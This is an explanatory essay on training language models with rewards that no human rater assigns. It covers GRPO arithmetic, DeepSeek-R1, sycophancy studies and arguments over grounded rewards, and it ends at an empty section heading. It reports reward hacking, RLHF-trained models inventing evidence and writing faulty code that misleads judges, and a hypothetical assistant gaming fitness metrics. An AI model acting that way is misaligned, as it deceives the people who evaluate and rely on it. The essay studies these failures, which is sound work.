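# Can AI models trained without human raters be trusted to reason well?

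## How models are trained without human raters

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, they fit it to trillions of tokens of existing text, after which it can continue almost any document but answers questions unreliably. In post-training, they adjust it to make its answers useful. Much of post-training consists of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

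For several years, human raters scored or ranked a model's answers, and developers used those ratings as the reward in training. Since late 2024, developers have relied increasingly on rewards that no person assigns. A program checks the answer, a script compares the model's answers with each other, or a second model grades them. Scores on mathematics and programming tests rose sharply, but higher scores don't by themselves show that the models reason soundly or judge in ways that fit human values. Whether they do depends largely on where the reward comes from and what it leaves out.

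### Reinforcement learning on a language model

In each round of training, the developer gives the model a question and samples several answers. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Some procedure gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. An optimiser then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens in high-reward answers more probable and those in low-reward answers less probable. The next round starts from the changed model, and a large run has thousands of rounds.

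Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model already produces at least some of the time. It doesn't give the model written examples to imitate, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the other main tool of post-training. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reinforcement learning as turning behaviours that work only occasionally in the starting model into robust ones. Lambert adds that this kind of training for reasoning seems to have become viable only with the leading models of about 2024 onwards, which suggests that the starting model has to be fairly capable already.

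*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reward, which defines what counts as good, from the optimiser, which sets how far each round of training moves the model. A developer can therefore replace the human raters with another source of scores and leave the rest of the training process unchanged.

### Four sources of reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. People cannot rate the millions of answers that a large training run samples, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices and use its score as the reward. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no answer key. A good explanation is clear, complete and helpful, and scoring it requires a learned model of what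 people prefer. Because the reward model only approximates those preferences, long training against it encourages reward hacking, in which the model being trained obtains a high reward without doing the intended task.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker, which papers tend to call a verifier. This is a program that tests each answer and usually returns 1 or 0. For an arithmetic problem, the checker extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with a key. For code, it runs the program on test inputs. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*, where they used it as the last training stage for a family of open models. According to Lambert, the team first meant to name it after "ground truth", a correct answer fixed independently of the model, but many different programs can be correct, and a test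 accepts any of them. In his example, the model has to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the checker tests it at three inputs. A function that returned only those three values would also earn the reward.

Label-free training computes the reward from the model's own outputs, without ground truth. One version, the majority-vote reward, rewards every sampled answer that matches the model's most frequent answer. Another rewards confidence, for instance by favouring answers to which the model assigns high probability. Yang and colleagues caution that an answer's low surprise means only that the model assigns it a high probability, not that it is correct.

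The fourth source is an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. It suits essays, advice and other work for which no checker exists. Developers often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the resulting grade is called a rubric reward. Yang and colleagues survey several ways to get the criteria. One method derives a rubric for each prompt from an expert's answer, another extracts a checklist from the user's instructions, and a medical system pairs a simulated patient with a program that generates rubrics for each consultation.

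### The RLVR objective and one update

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the RLVR objective as a loss to minimise. With the sign turned round, so that training maximises it, the objective reads:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,\,y^*)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[\,v(y, y^*)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

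Here $q$ is a question and $y^*$ is its reference answer, both from the training set $D$. The model with parameters $\theta$ is $\pi_\theta$, $y$ is an answer sampled from it, and $v$ is the checker. The first term is the share of answers that pass the check. The second is a penalty, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. RLHF has the same form, with the reward model's score in place of $v$.

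The most common way of climbing this objective is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one against the group:

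$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. A positive advantage raises the probability of that answer and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, for which the answer key gives 77. It samples eight answers, of which four end in 77 and the others in 78, 78, 75 and 58. The rewards are therefore four ones and four zeros, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, because every reward lies exactly 0.5 from the mean. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The optimiser then raises the probability of the four correct answers and lowers that of the four wrong ones, giving each answer equal weight. GRPO also limits the size of the update. Once the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old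 one passes a set limit, moving it further does not improve the training objective.

The balance changes with the difficulty of the question:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

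When the model rarely answers a question correctly, training strongly reinforces the correct answers it does produce. The model learns nothing from a question it always fails, because every reward equals the mean. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes that implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This fits Lambert's remark that the method needed capable models to start from.

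*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage when the reward depends only on the outcome. Suppose one of the four answers that reached 77 left out 2 and 7 and counted 9 as a prime. The errors cancel, so the optimiser reinforces every line of that answer, including the mistakes, exactly as it would reinforce a correct one. A careful derivation with a slip in the final addition gets −1 on every token. Over many questions, bad arguments should reach the right number less often than good ones, so training probably favours good arguments on average, though how strongly is an empirical question. GRPO can also take a reward for each step, but then something has to grade the steps.

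### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its successor

DeepSeek's two reasoning models of January 2025 are old by now, but they allow an unusually clean comparison because the company trained the first on checked answers alone and documented what it added to make the second. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning before the answer, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, between a pair of tags. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this stage because it had seen models exploit them in long runs.

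Each training step used 32 questions and sampled 16 answers to each. The run lasted 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million answers, none of them scored by a human rater. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

R1-Zero's gain in correct answers appears to be real, rather than a result of having seen the problems before. DeepSeek filtered out passages that overlapped with test problems, but admits that the filter misses paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national olympiad is better evidence because it took place after the pretraining data's cutoff date. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, which has the same pretrained base.

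The traces also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as reflection emerging spontaneously. However, "wait" surged after about step 8,000, and the engineers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, so part of the surge may be due to the extra room. Counting these words also doesn't establish that the re-checking they signal changed any answers.

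R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read because they were poorly laid out and mixed English and Chinese, sometimes within a single line of thought. The pretraining text was mostly in those two languages, and the reward didn't depend on the text between the tags, so a muddled trace that ended in the right number received the same reward as a clear one. DeepSeek later tested a reward for keeping to one language on a much smaller model, with seven billion parameters. Language consistency declined during training without this reward and held steady with it, though the reward slightly lowered the model's coding score.

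For the successor, R1, the company put several human preferences back:

- Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same manner, people checked the results, and R1 learned from these examples before its reinforcement learning began.
- A language-consistency reward paid for the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language.
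- A helpfulness reward model scored the final answers to general requests, such as writing and editing.
- A safety reward model, fitted to 106,000 prompts whose answers carried the label "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines, scored trace and answer together.

An AI model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the 66,000 pairs of answers behind the helpfulness signal. It followed a human-written prompt that told it to look for helpfulness, relevance and concision. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because using them for longer led to reward hacking. The helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

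That final stage raised R1's score from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers to everyday requests. Its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, and on the Chinese olympiad the full R1 did worse than R1-Zero, 78.8% against 88.1%. Training on right answers and training on preferences evidently affected different abilities. Developers still do both, and Lambert notes that training reasoning models still involves a great deal of RLHF.

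### The human judgement that remains

Models trained without human raters still depend on other human contributions, beginning with pretraining text. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including plenty of worked mathematics and code. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this material enabled the model to generate plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had used human ratings to train its chat models, so the raters' preferences presumably influenced even R1-Zero slightly.

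People also choose the tasks. DeepSeek's reasoning set contained about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. That was a sensible engineering decision, but it excluded the one kind of mathematics problem in which the argument is the answer.

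The standards used to grade models also depend on people. Someone wrote the answer keys for the exam questions. Tests for code draw on people's work even when a model generates them. For several thousand contest problems without public tests, DeepSeek had an earlier model write candidate tests, discarded any that correct submissions failed, and kept those that caught faulty submissions. Rubrics are based on experts' answers, professional standards or a developer's idea of quality.

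Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels, with higher levels requiring less continuing human input. They put answer keys on the lowest level, alongside individual human ratings, because every new question needs a new key. Reward models and AI judges with rubrics are one level up because one set of human criteria serves many answers. Rewards based on the model's own confidence or agreement are higher still. This ranking is right about the labour involved, even though RLVR seems more automatic than RLHF. Methods at the higher levels need less human work, but they also have less independent evidence to catch an error that the model makes consistently.

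### Five questions about reasoning well

"Reasoning well" covers several things that can come apart. R1-Zero's test scores bear directly on only the first of these:

1. Is the answer right? A checker measures this, within its domain and as far as its key or tests are sound.
2. Is the argument sound? The solver who dropped 2 and 7 and added 9 got the right sum from a bad argument, and a reward on outcomes pays for both alike.
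3. Does the trace show what produced the answer? A trace can be a valid argument and still not be the reason why the model gave that answer. *DeepSeek-R1* contains a frank warning here. The conversational first-person style of R1's traces came from DeepSeek's own engineering, largely to please users, and it may win trust that the model has not earned.
4. Does the model know when it may be wrong? This is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A reward of 1 or 0 pays a lucky guess as much as a secure result, and "I don't know" earns the same zero as a confident mistake.
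5. Does its judgement fit human values? Reasonable people disagree about what to tell a dying relative or how to weigh a promise against a harm, and nobody has an answer key for a checker to use.

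## The argument over replacing human judgement with checkable rewards

The most obvious reason to replace human raters is cost, but proponents of checkable rewards also make two arguments about quality. They argue that raters reward answers that convince them, whether or not the answers are right, and that raters' judgement limits what a model can learn, because raters cannot reward what they fail to recognise as good. Critics reply that a reward can measure something real and still not describe what people want. They add that rewarding final answers does little to determine the reasoning behind them.

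### Raters and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which developers have long since replaced. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

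To see whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, then used a statistical model to predict from those features which answer the rater had picked. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being picked by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers. The researchers found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, so some of it probably came from earlier stages of training and would have remained without the raters.

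A small bias among raters can still grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let $r$ be the reward model's score. With $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, light training changes the rate of endorsement by approximately

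$$\Delta \Pr(A=1) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, r)$$

where the covariance runs over the answers that the starting model gives to that prompt. Endorsement becomes more common if endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, the covariance is close to zero and little changes.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many samples made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others.

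Shapira and colleagues argue that a correctly specified checker cannot have this bias, because its score tracks correctness itself. They take their result as support for feedback that doesn't come from human raters. That conclusion follows for questions with an answer key, but not for questions such as whether to forgive a brother, where a checker has no correct answer to track.

The latest evidence is more favourable to raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often the right response, for example when the user has stated a fact correctly. They used a language model to grade how valid users' claims were and how far each answer agreed with them, across three public collections of human preferences. Each gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer,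 minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose the answers | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

A tie was the most common result in all three collections. The gaps were often largest where the user was right, and Community Alignment's annotators were slightly less likely to prefer an answer that agreed with an invalid moral claim. The grader matched the human majority on 92% of the 299 examples in its first test, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence. The 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena is too large to discount for that reason. People who vote there are often judging replies to their own questions.

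How much raters favour agreement thus seems to depend heavily on who they are and what the developer asks of them. Replacing them with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on rubrics that stressed values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that played those values down.

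### Raters and wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's errors harder to spot, even when no user has stated a belief to agree with. One seven-billion-parameter model answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choices, and another of the same size wrote programs for coding challenges. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten engineering and computer-science students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know whether a response came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

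Training barely improved the share of correct answers, yet the judges approved of the answers more often and made more mistakes:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgements of this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
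| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong options contained fewer contradictions. The faulty programs became harder to read, and some of them passed every test the judges wrote.

These numbers would be a strong argument against raters if the training had been sound. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model in the reading task wasn't given the story. It scored only the argument, so it could reward plausibility but not truth. The code also cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to about 480, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer held enough information to settle the question. A model without that information can't learn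 to be right, so training can only make it better at sounding right. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information by design, because judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full story either, but their paper doesn't mention this.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, this time giving the whole story to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer base model and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again withheld part of the story but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human judging, so it is unclear how much of the effect on people would remain. Still, their result suggests that a reward learned from human preferences can teach a model to be correct, provided that the scorer has access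 to the relevant facts.

The programming result has fewer such problems, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. But it is odd evidence against raters, because the reward came from tests. Wen and colleagues lacked enough human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule imitated their judges, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program, but the training was in effect RLVR with a bad test suite. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the model got better at its task and its remaining errors misled the judges far less often. Accurate rewards worked better than flawed ones here, but rewards can be flawed for reasons other than raters' mistakes.

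### The ceiling on human prejudgement

Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, observe in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human raters usually judge an answer before seeing its consequences. They argue that this prejudgement puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because a system can't discover strategies that its raters underrate. This objection would apply even to careful raters with plenty of time. Silver and Sutton would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals the environment produces after the system has acted. For example, exam results could reward a language tutor, and measurements of tensile strength could reward a system that designs materials. People can also provide grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it tasted good, whereas an expert who approves of the recipe after only reading it is prejudging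 the cake.

Supporters of checkable rewards draw their best evidence from games and formal mathematics. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

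Raters can't reward what they can't recognise, but how much this limits a model is an empirical question, and the answer must differ from task to task. People often recognise solutions they would never have found, such as the answer to a crossword clue. Raters may be able to check short proofs that are well beyond their ability to write, but even an expert may have little idea which of two plans to reform a pension system over thirty years is better. Silver and Sutton also assume that useful grounded signals exist outside games and laboratories, and they list dozens of candidates, from crop yields to profit. They concede that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded in simulators but never extended to open-ended problems where the reward is hard to define.

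RLVR as most developers practise it only partly fits Silver and Sutton's proposal. Running a program to see whether it works is a grounded test, but an answer key records what experts already believe. Silver and Sutton warn that training a system to match experts' answers can pass on the experts' errors, and suggest that a system trained this way 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. That isn't a serious risk in competition arithmetic, but in medicine or economics, where experts are sometimes wrong, an answer key could limit a model in much the same way as a human rater.

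### Whether a grounded reward describes what people want

Silver and Sutton know that a single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant. They sketch a reward function in which a neural network selects signals to suit the user's request. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with the paper he criticizes that powerful future systems will learn mainly by reinforcement. He expects these systems to resemble MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games, more than today's language models. But he strongly rejects the idea that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such systems follow instructions or care about people's welfare. Rewards grounded in the world do not by themselves specify what people want. In another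 post, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes part of the difficulty to programmers writing reward functions in code rather than in natural language.

In the fitness example, an assistant could earn a high reward without making anyone fitter. It could recommend a beta blocker to slow the heart, a sedative to lengthen sleep, and a phone strapped to a dog's collar to add steps. Better sensors wouldn't help, because the measurements would already be accurate. Someone still has to decide what to measure and notice when the choice was a bad one.

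Silver and Sutton answer that users can notice when the reward function is wrong. Users would report how satisfied they are while the system learns, and the system would use those reports to adjust the function and correct its mistakes. They describe user feedback as the top-level goal, which the grounded signals serve. They hope a small amount of human data could then steer a large amount of automatic learning.

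That should work for faults that users notice and dislike, as most people would notice the dog. It works less well for the sedative, because a well-rested user may be satisfied. The scheme also restores human approval, which the advocates of checkable rewards distrusted, as the final authority. Chandna and colleagues doubt the experiments by Wen and colleagues, but they accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in production systems, because those systems were optimised for users' feedback rather than for the verdicts of paid annotators.

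Another possible answer is that developers can fix the problem through ordinary debugging. If training can teach a model that right answers are rewarded, it can presumably also teach it that lying and cheating are not, as long as developers catch the model doing so. Nobody can yet test whether they would keep catching it in the systems Byrnes has in mind. His pessimism also depends on a forecast, since he is describing a kind of AI that relies on reinforcement far more than current systems do. Language models at least begin with a great deal of human text about what people want. The narrower claim that an accurate measurement may measure the wrong thing does not depend on a forecast.

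### Why a reward on answers leaves the reasoning open

Byrnes's objection concerns what the reward measures. A separate objection applies even where the answer key is flawless and right answers are exactly what people want. Split a model's output into a trace $z$ and a final answer $a$, and suppose that the checker $v$ compares only $a$ with the reference answer $y^*$. The expected reward on question $q$ is

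$$\sum_a v(a, y^*)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid q), \qquad \text{where } \pi_\theta(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z, a \mid q)$$

The second sum adds up all the traces that lead to the same answer, so two models that give each answer equally often earn the same expected reward, however differently they reason. In the update with four correct answers out of eight, a solution in which two errors cancelled out got the same +1 as a solution without errors.

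No experiment could overturn this, because it's a matter of arithmetic. But it covers only the reward, and training has other ingredients. The penalty for drifting from the reference model does depend on the trace, since it compares probabilities token by token. Its effect follows from a standard formula, also used by Shapira and colleagues, for the ideal model that maximises reward minus penalty exactly:

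$$\pi^*(z, a \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z, a \mid q)\; e^{\,v(a, y^*)/\beta}$$

Every trace that ends in the same answer has the same exponential factor. Ideal training would therefore make the answer 77 more frequent but leave the mix of good and bad arguments for 77 as it was in the reference model.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly before training, with sound reasoning behind 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Overall, 44% of its reasoning traces are sound. If training brings it close to 100% correct, about 80% of its traces will be sound, which is a large improvement from a reward that ignores reasoning. The improvement stops there because right answers earn the same reward whether or not the reasoning behind them is sound.

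The formula treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, which probably helps. A method that works on thousands of questions is reinforced thousands of times, while a particular pair of cancelling errors may never recur. This should give good arguments a further advantage, though only measurements of reasoning traces can show how large it is.

A shortcut that works on most questions can earn as much reward as a sound method, so it is harder to dismiss than a lucky accident. Suppose a model must say whether numbers above 5 are prime. A sound method is to try dividing each number by every prime up to its square root, but the model gets the arithmetic wrong on one question in ten. A shortcut is to call a number prime if it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The shortcut is always right on nine-tenths of the training questions and always wrong on the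 rest, which are numbers such as 91 (7 × 13). Both methods are therefore right 90% of the time and earn the same average reward. On a new set of questions in which half the numbers resemble 91, the shortcut's accuracy drops to 50%, while the sound method's stays at about 90%.

GRPO would favour the shortcut over the sound method. It divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences on questions the model nearly always gets right, and the shortcut does slightly better on those questions. If a model used each method half the time, with groups of eight answers, the average advantage would be about +0.03 for the shortcut and −0.03 for the sound method.

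A developer who suspected the shortcut could add more numbers like 91 so that training favoured sound reasoning again. Rewarding correct answers need not produce bad reasoning, but someone has to think of training questions on which bad reasoning leads to wrong answers. How often real question sets allow such shortcuts is also an empirical question.

A formal proof checker like the one used to train AlphaProof checks every step, so it rejects a proof that reaches the right conclusion through two cancelling errors. AlphaProof is Silver and Sutton's most impressive example from mathematics, but because its reward depends on the whole argument, it gives little support to training on final answers alone.

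They would nonetheless resist any attempt to make traces resemble good human reasoning. They think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and they note that AlphaProof proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. If so, leaving the reasoning unconstrained is an advantage, because it lets a system find methods that no person would have taught it. But an unfamiliar method and a bad shortcut may look equally strange to the person deciding whether to rely on the result.

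### The verifier's law and work that nobody can check

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku takes a long time, for example, but a glance or two is enough to check the solution. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check, and that AI will eventually do everything that is both solvable and easy to check. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a commentary in Chinese, lists his five conditions for easy checking:

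- The task has an objectively right answer.
- A check takes only seconds.
- Many candidate answers can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check corresponds closely to real quality.
- The reward is continuous, so that it can rank answers from better to worse.

"Law" is too strong a word for Wei's claim, which generalises from a run of successes and relates two quantities that nobody has defined units for. RLVR's usual reward of 1 or 0 works well without meeting the fifth condition, so at least one of the conditions is helpful but not necessary. As a rule of thumb, the claim fits the record so far, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved without any raters in mathematics and programming.

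People can also make a task easier to check, and so trainable, by writing an answer key for a set of competition problems or a test suite for a program. *Rethinking verifiability* separates two situations that the law combines. Some tasks come with their own check, such as a program with a complete set of tests. For others, the developer has answers to a set of related practice problems but not to the problem people actually want solved. Training then rewards success on the practice problems, and success on the real one depends on how well the model's methods carry over. The prime-number shortcut would score 90% in such training.

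Nobody can check much of the work that people ask models to do. Proposing a scientific hypothesis takes an afternoon, but testing it may take years. Moral advice is even harder to check, because people disagree about whether it has a right answer. If the law is correct, models should improve more slowly at such work than at mathematics, and developers will be tempted to train them on a related task that a program can score. For instance, a program could score essays by counting citations and confirming that the sources exist. A model trained this way would learn to cite real sources but might still misreport their findings.

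The law is consistent with improvement on uncheckable work. R1's score on everyday requests rose in the training stage that included preference rewards. Some skill may also carry over from mathematics, since the habit of re-reading a step is useful in many kinds of argument. But mathematics scores don't measure how much carries over. Someone has to grade the essays or the advice directly, and if no program can check the work, the graders must be human, with the same limits on their time and knowledge.

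## What theory says about rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The simplest theory of label-free training predicts that it can only strengthen the answers a model already favours, whether or not they are right. In practice, such training often achieves most of the gain that training on correct answers would, at least for a while. Theoretical work from 2026 tries to explain both the gains and the collapse that can follow them, mainly by analysing how training on one question changes the model's answers to others through shared parameters.

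### Agreement and confidence as rewards

For the majority-vote reward, the model writes $n$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a question $q$. If $a(y)$ is the final answer in response $y$, then

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a(y_j)=a],\qquad r(y_i)=\mathbf{1}[a(y_i)=\hat a]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first formula finds the most frequent answer $\hat a$, and the second pays every response that gave it. "Majority" is a loose word here, since five matching answers out of 16 win if the other eleven are scattered. A softer version pays each response the fraction of the group that agrees with it, which would be 5/16 for those five.

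Confidence rewards need only one response. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, collect several formulas, including these two:

$$r_{\text{prob}}(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t}),\qquad r_{\text{ent}}(y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$. The first reward is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. The second penalizes the entropy $H$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, so the reward is highest when the model is nearly certain at every step. A third variant, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal for all tokens.

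Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, use the steps of the model's reasoning instead. After each step, they measure the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer. They found that when the model is correct, it tends to favour its final answer early and stay with it, and when it is incorrect, it tends to take longer to settle. They reward the first pattern. They were worried about shortcuts such as answering "0" to every problem, which would win every vote. But this reward also depends on the model's own probabilities, and a model with a firm false belief may settle on its answer early too.

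### Why more votes don't rescue a wrong favourite

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sampled response has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others. With an odd number of votes $n$, the vote picks the right answer with probability

$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,0.4^{k}\,0.6^{\,n-k}$$

If each response has a 40% chance of being right, the majority answer is right 40% of the time with one vote, about 25% with 11 votes and about 2% with 101. If the chance is 60%, those figures become 60%, 75% and 98%. Extra votes reduce the effect of chance, so they more reliably identify the answer the model is most likely to give, but they add no evidence about whether that answer is true.

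Voting is more likely to pick the right answer when there are many possible answers. A right answer that appears in only 30% of responses still wins if the wrong ones are spread over dozens of numbers. The method therefore depends on wrong answers being different from each other, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often they are. His main comparison used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Turning the trace on or off doesn't change the parameters, so differences in training cannot explain the result.

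With the trace, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks). On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. Althoubi also compared only problems where both modes made at least two errors, and the result held in all nine cases with enough data. Several of the differences could be due to chance, so their consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any one of them.

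Reasoning hurt voting only slightly overall because it also made errors less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half the responses were right fell from 37% to 14%. Althoubi didn't train any models, so his experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning has the same effect. But it does suggest that the errors a reasoning model still makes tend to win the vote.

His results are also discouraging for confidence rewards. He tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a plain vote. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer without a reasoning trace but an incorrect one with a trace.

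A bad vote can be hard to spot from the average accuracy of the rewards. Suppose five of 16 responses agree on a wrong number and the other eleven give various other wrong numbers. Those eleven responses correctly receive zero reward, but training reinforces the wrong answer shared by the other five. *TRUER* (2026) reports an audit of majority-vote training on MATH-500 in which rewards matched true correctness on about 94% of responses, both early and late in the run. By the end, 82% of the reward errors came from rewarding wrong answers.

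### Sharpening on a single question

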